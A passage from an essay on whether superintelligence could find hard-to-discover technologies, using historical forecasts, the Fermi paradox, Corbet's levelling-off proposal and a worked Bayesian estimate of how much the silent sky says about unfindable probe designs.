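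Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would work by suggesting that researchers start by considering a billion AIs at the level of human experts. If those could build the technology within a few years, more intelligent ones could too. The reasoning is weaker in the other direction, because failing to find a route does not prove that a more intelligent system would fail.

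Such studies have sometimes made useful predictions, and Epoch AI gives two examples in reply to the objection that they never do. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide system of communication satellites about 19 years before it became practical. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that a list of all such predictions might look much worse. In both cases the physics was simple and each part had a clear purpose. A technology that depended on finding one working design among 10¹⁵⁰ would be far harder to assess this way.

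### Are missing aliens evidence of unfindable technology?

If self-replicating probes are possible, some older civilisation might already have sent them here, yet we see no sign of anyone. This is the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg made it harder to explain by including other galaxies. They calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. One possible explanation is that nobody ever finds a working design for such probes.

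In *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025), the astronomer Robin Corbet proposes that technology levels off everywhere at a stage not very far beyond our own, and assumes that the Milky Way contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000. As signs that progress may be slowing, Corbet cites the slowdown in chip improvement, the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979, and a study that found scientific papers and patents becoming less disruptive. These trends are weak evidence for a permanent limit, because they cover only a few decades on one planet and AI's recent results in mathematics are evidence against a slowdown.

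Corbet accepts that near-future technology might be enough to send robots across the galaxy, so the levelling-off does not explain the missing probes by itself. In his account, civilisations stop exploring because they grow bored with meeting others like themselves and fear that their probes will turn dangerous. In one example, a civilisation whose probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light meets 100 others within about two million years and then loses interest. He does not argue that searches come to need too many resources.

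Corbet suggests that this explanation's weakest point may be that it has to hold for nearly every civilisation. If each of 100,000 civilisations independently had only a one-in-10,000 chance of continuing anyway, the chance that all of them would stop is about one in 22,000. A computational barrier has an advantage here, because the same mathematics applies to every civilisation, whatever it wants. But the barrier would have to be extremely hard to overcome, since a single lucky discovery would start the copying.

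Corbet's proposal competes with many other explanations. Life or intelligence may be so rare that nobody else is within reach, or civilisations may usually destroy themselves before they spread. Vallstrom suggests that extra resources benefit a rich civilisation so little that it has no reason to settle a whole galaxy. Marinko suspects that probes wear out before they can copy themselves. Finding a powerful alien beacon or a star surrounded by collectors would refute Corbet's proposal, but several of the other explanations could still be true.

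We can use Bayes' rule with illustrative numbers to estimate how much the silence should change our minds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that other civilisations are common and, independently, a 10% chance that nobody can ever find a working probe design. If civilisations are rare, we expect to see nothing. If they are common and such a design can be found, suppose the chance of seeing nothing is 20%, because they may all have died out or stayed at home. If they are common and no such design can be found, suppose it is 80%, since we might still have noticed a radio signal.

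| Case | Probability before looking | Chance of seeing nothing | Probability after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, probes findable | 45% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Rare, probes unfindable | 5% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Common, probes findable | 45% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Common, probes unfindable | 5% | 80% | 6.3% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two numbers before it, divided by 63%, the sum of these products. The probability that probes are unfindable rises from 10% to about 14%. The probability that civilisations are rare rises more, from 50% to 79%.

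The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Someone who is 95% sure that civilisations are common should raise the probability of unfindable probes to 27%. If they also think there is only a 1% chance that civilisations able to build probes would all stay out of sight, they should raise it to 60%. Someone who is 95% sure that civilisations are rare should hardly change the probability.

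Our own existence also weakens the evidence. If alien probes had taken the Earth apart a billion years ago, nobody would be here to notice, so observers would tend to see an empty sky nearby even if such probes were possible. "Unfindable" in this example also covers every reason nobody ever builds a working probe, including ageing materials and factories that cannot make all their own parts. Only part of the 14% would be due to a search too large for any computer.
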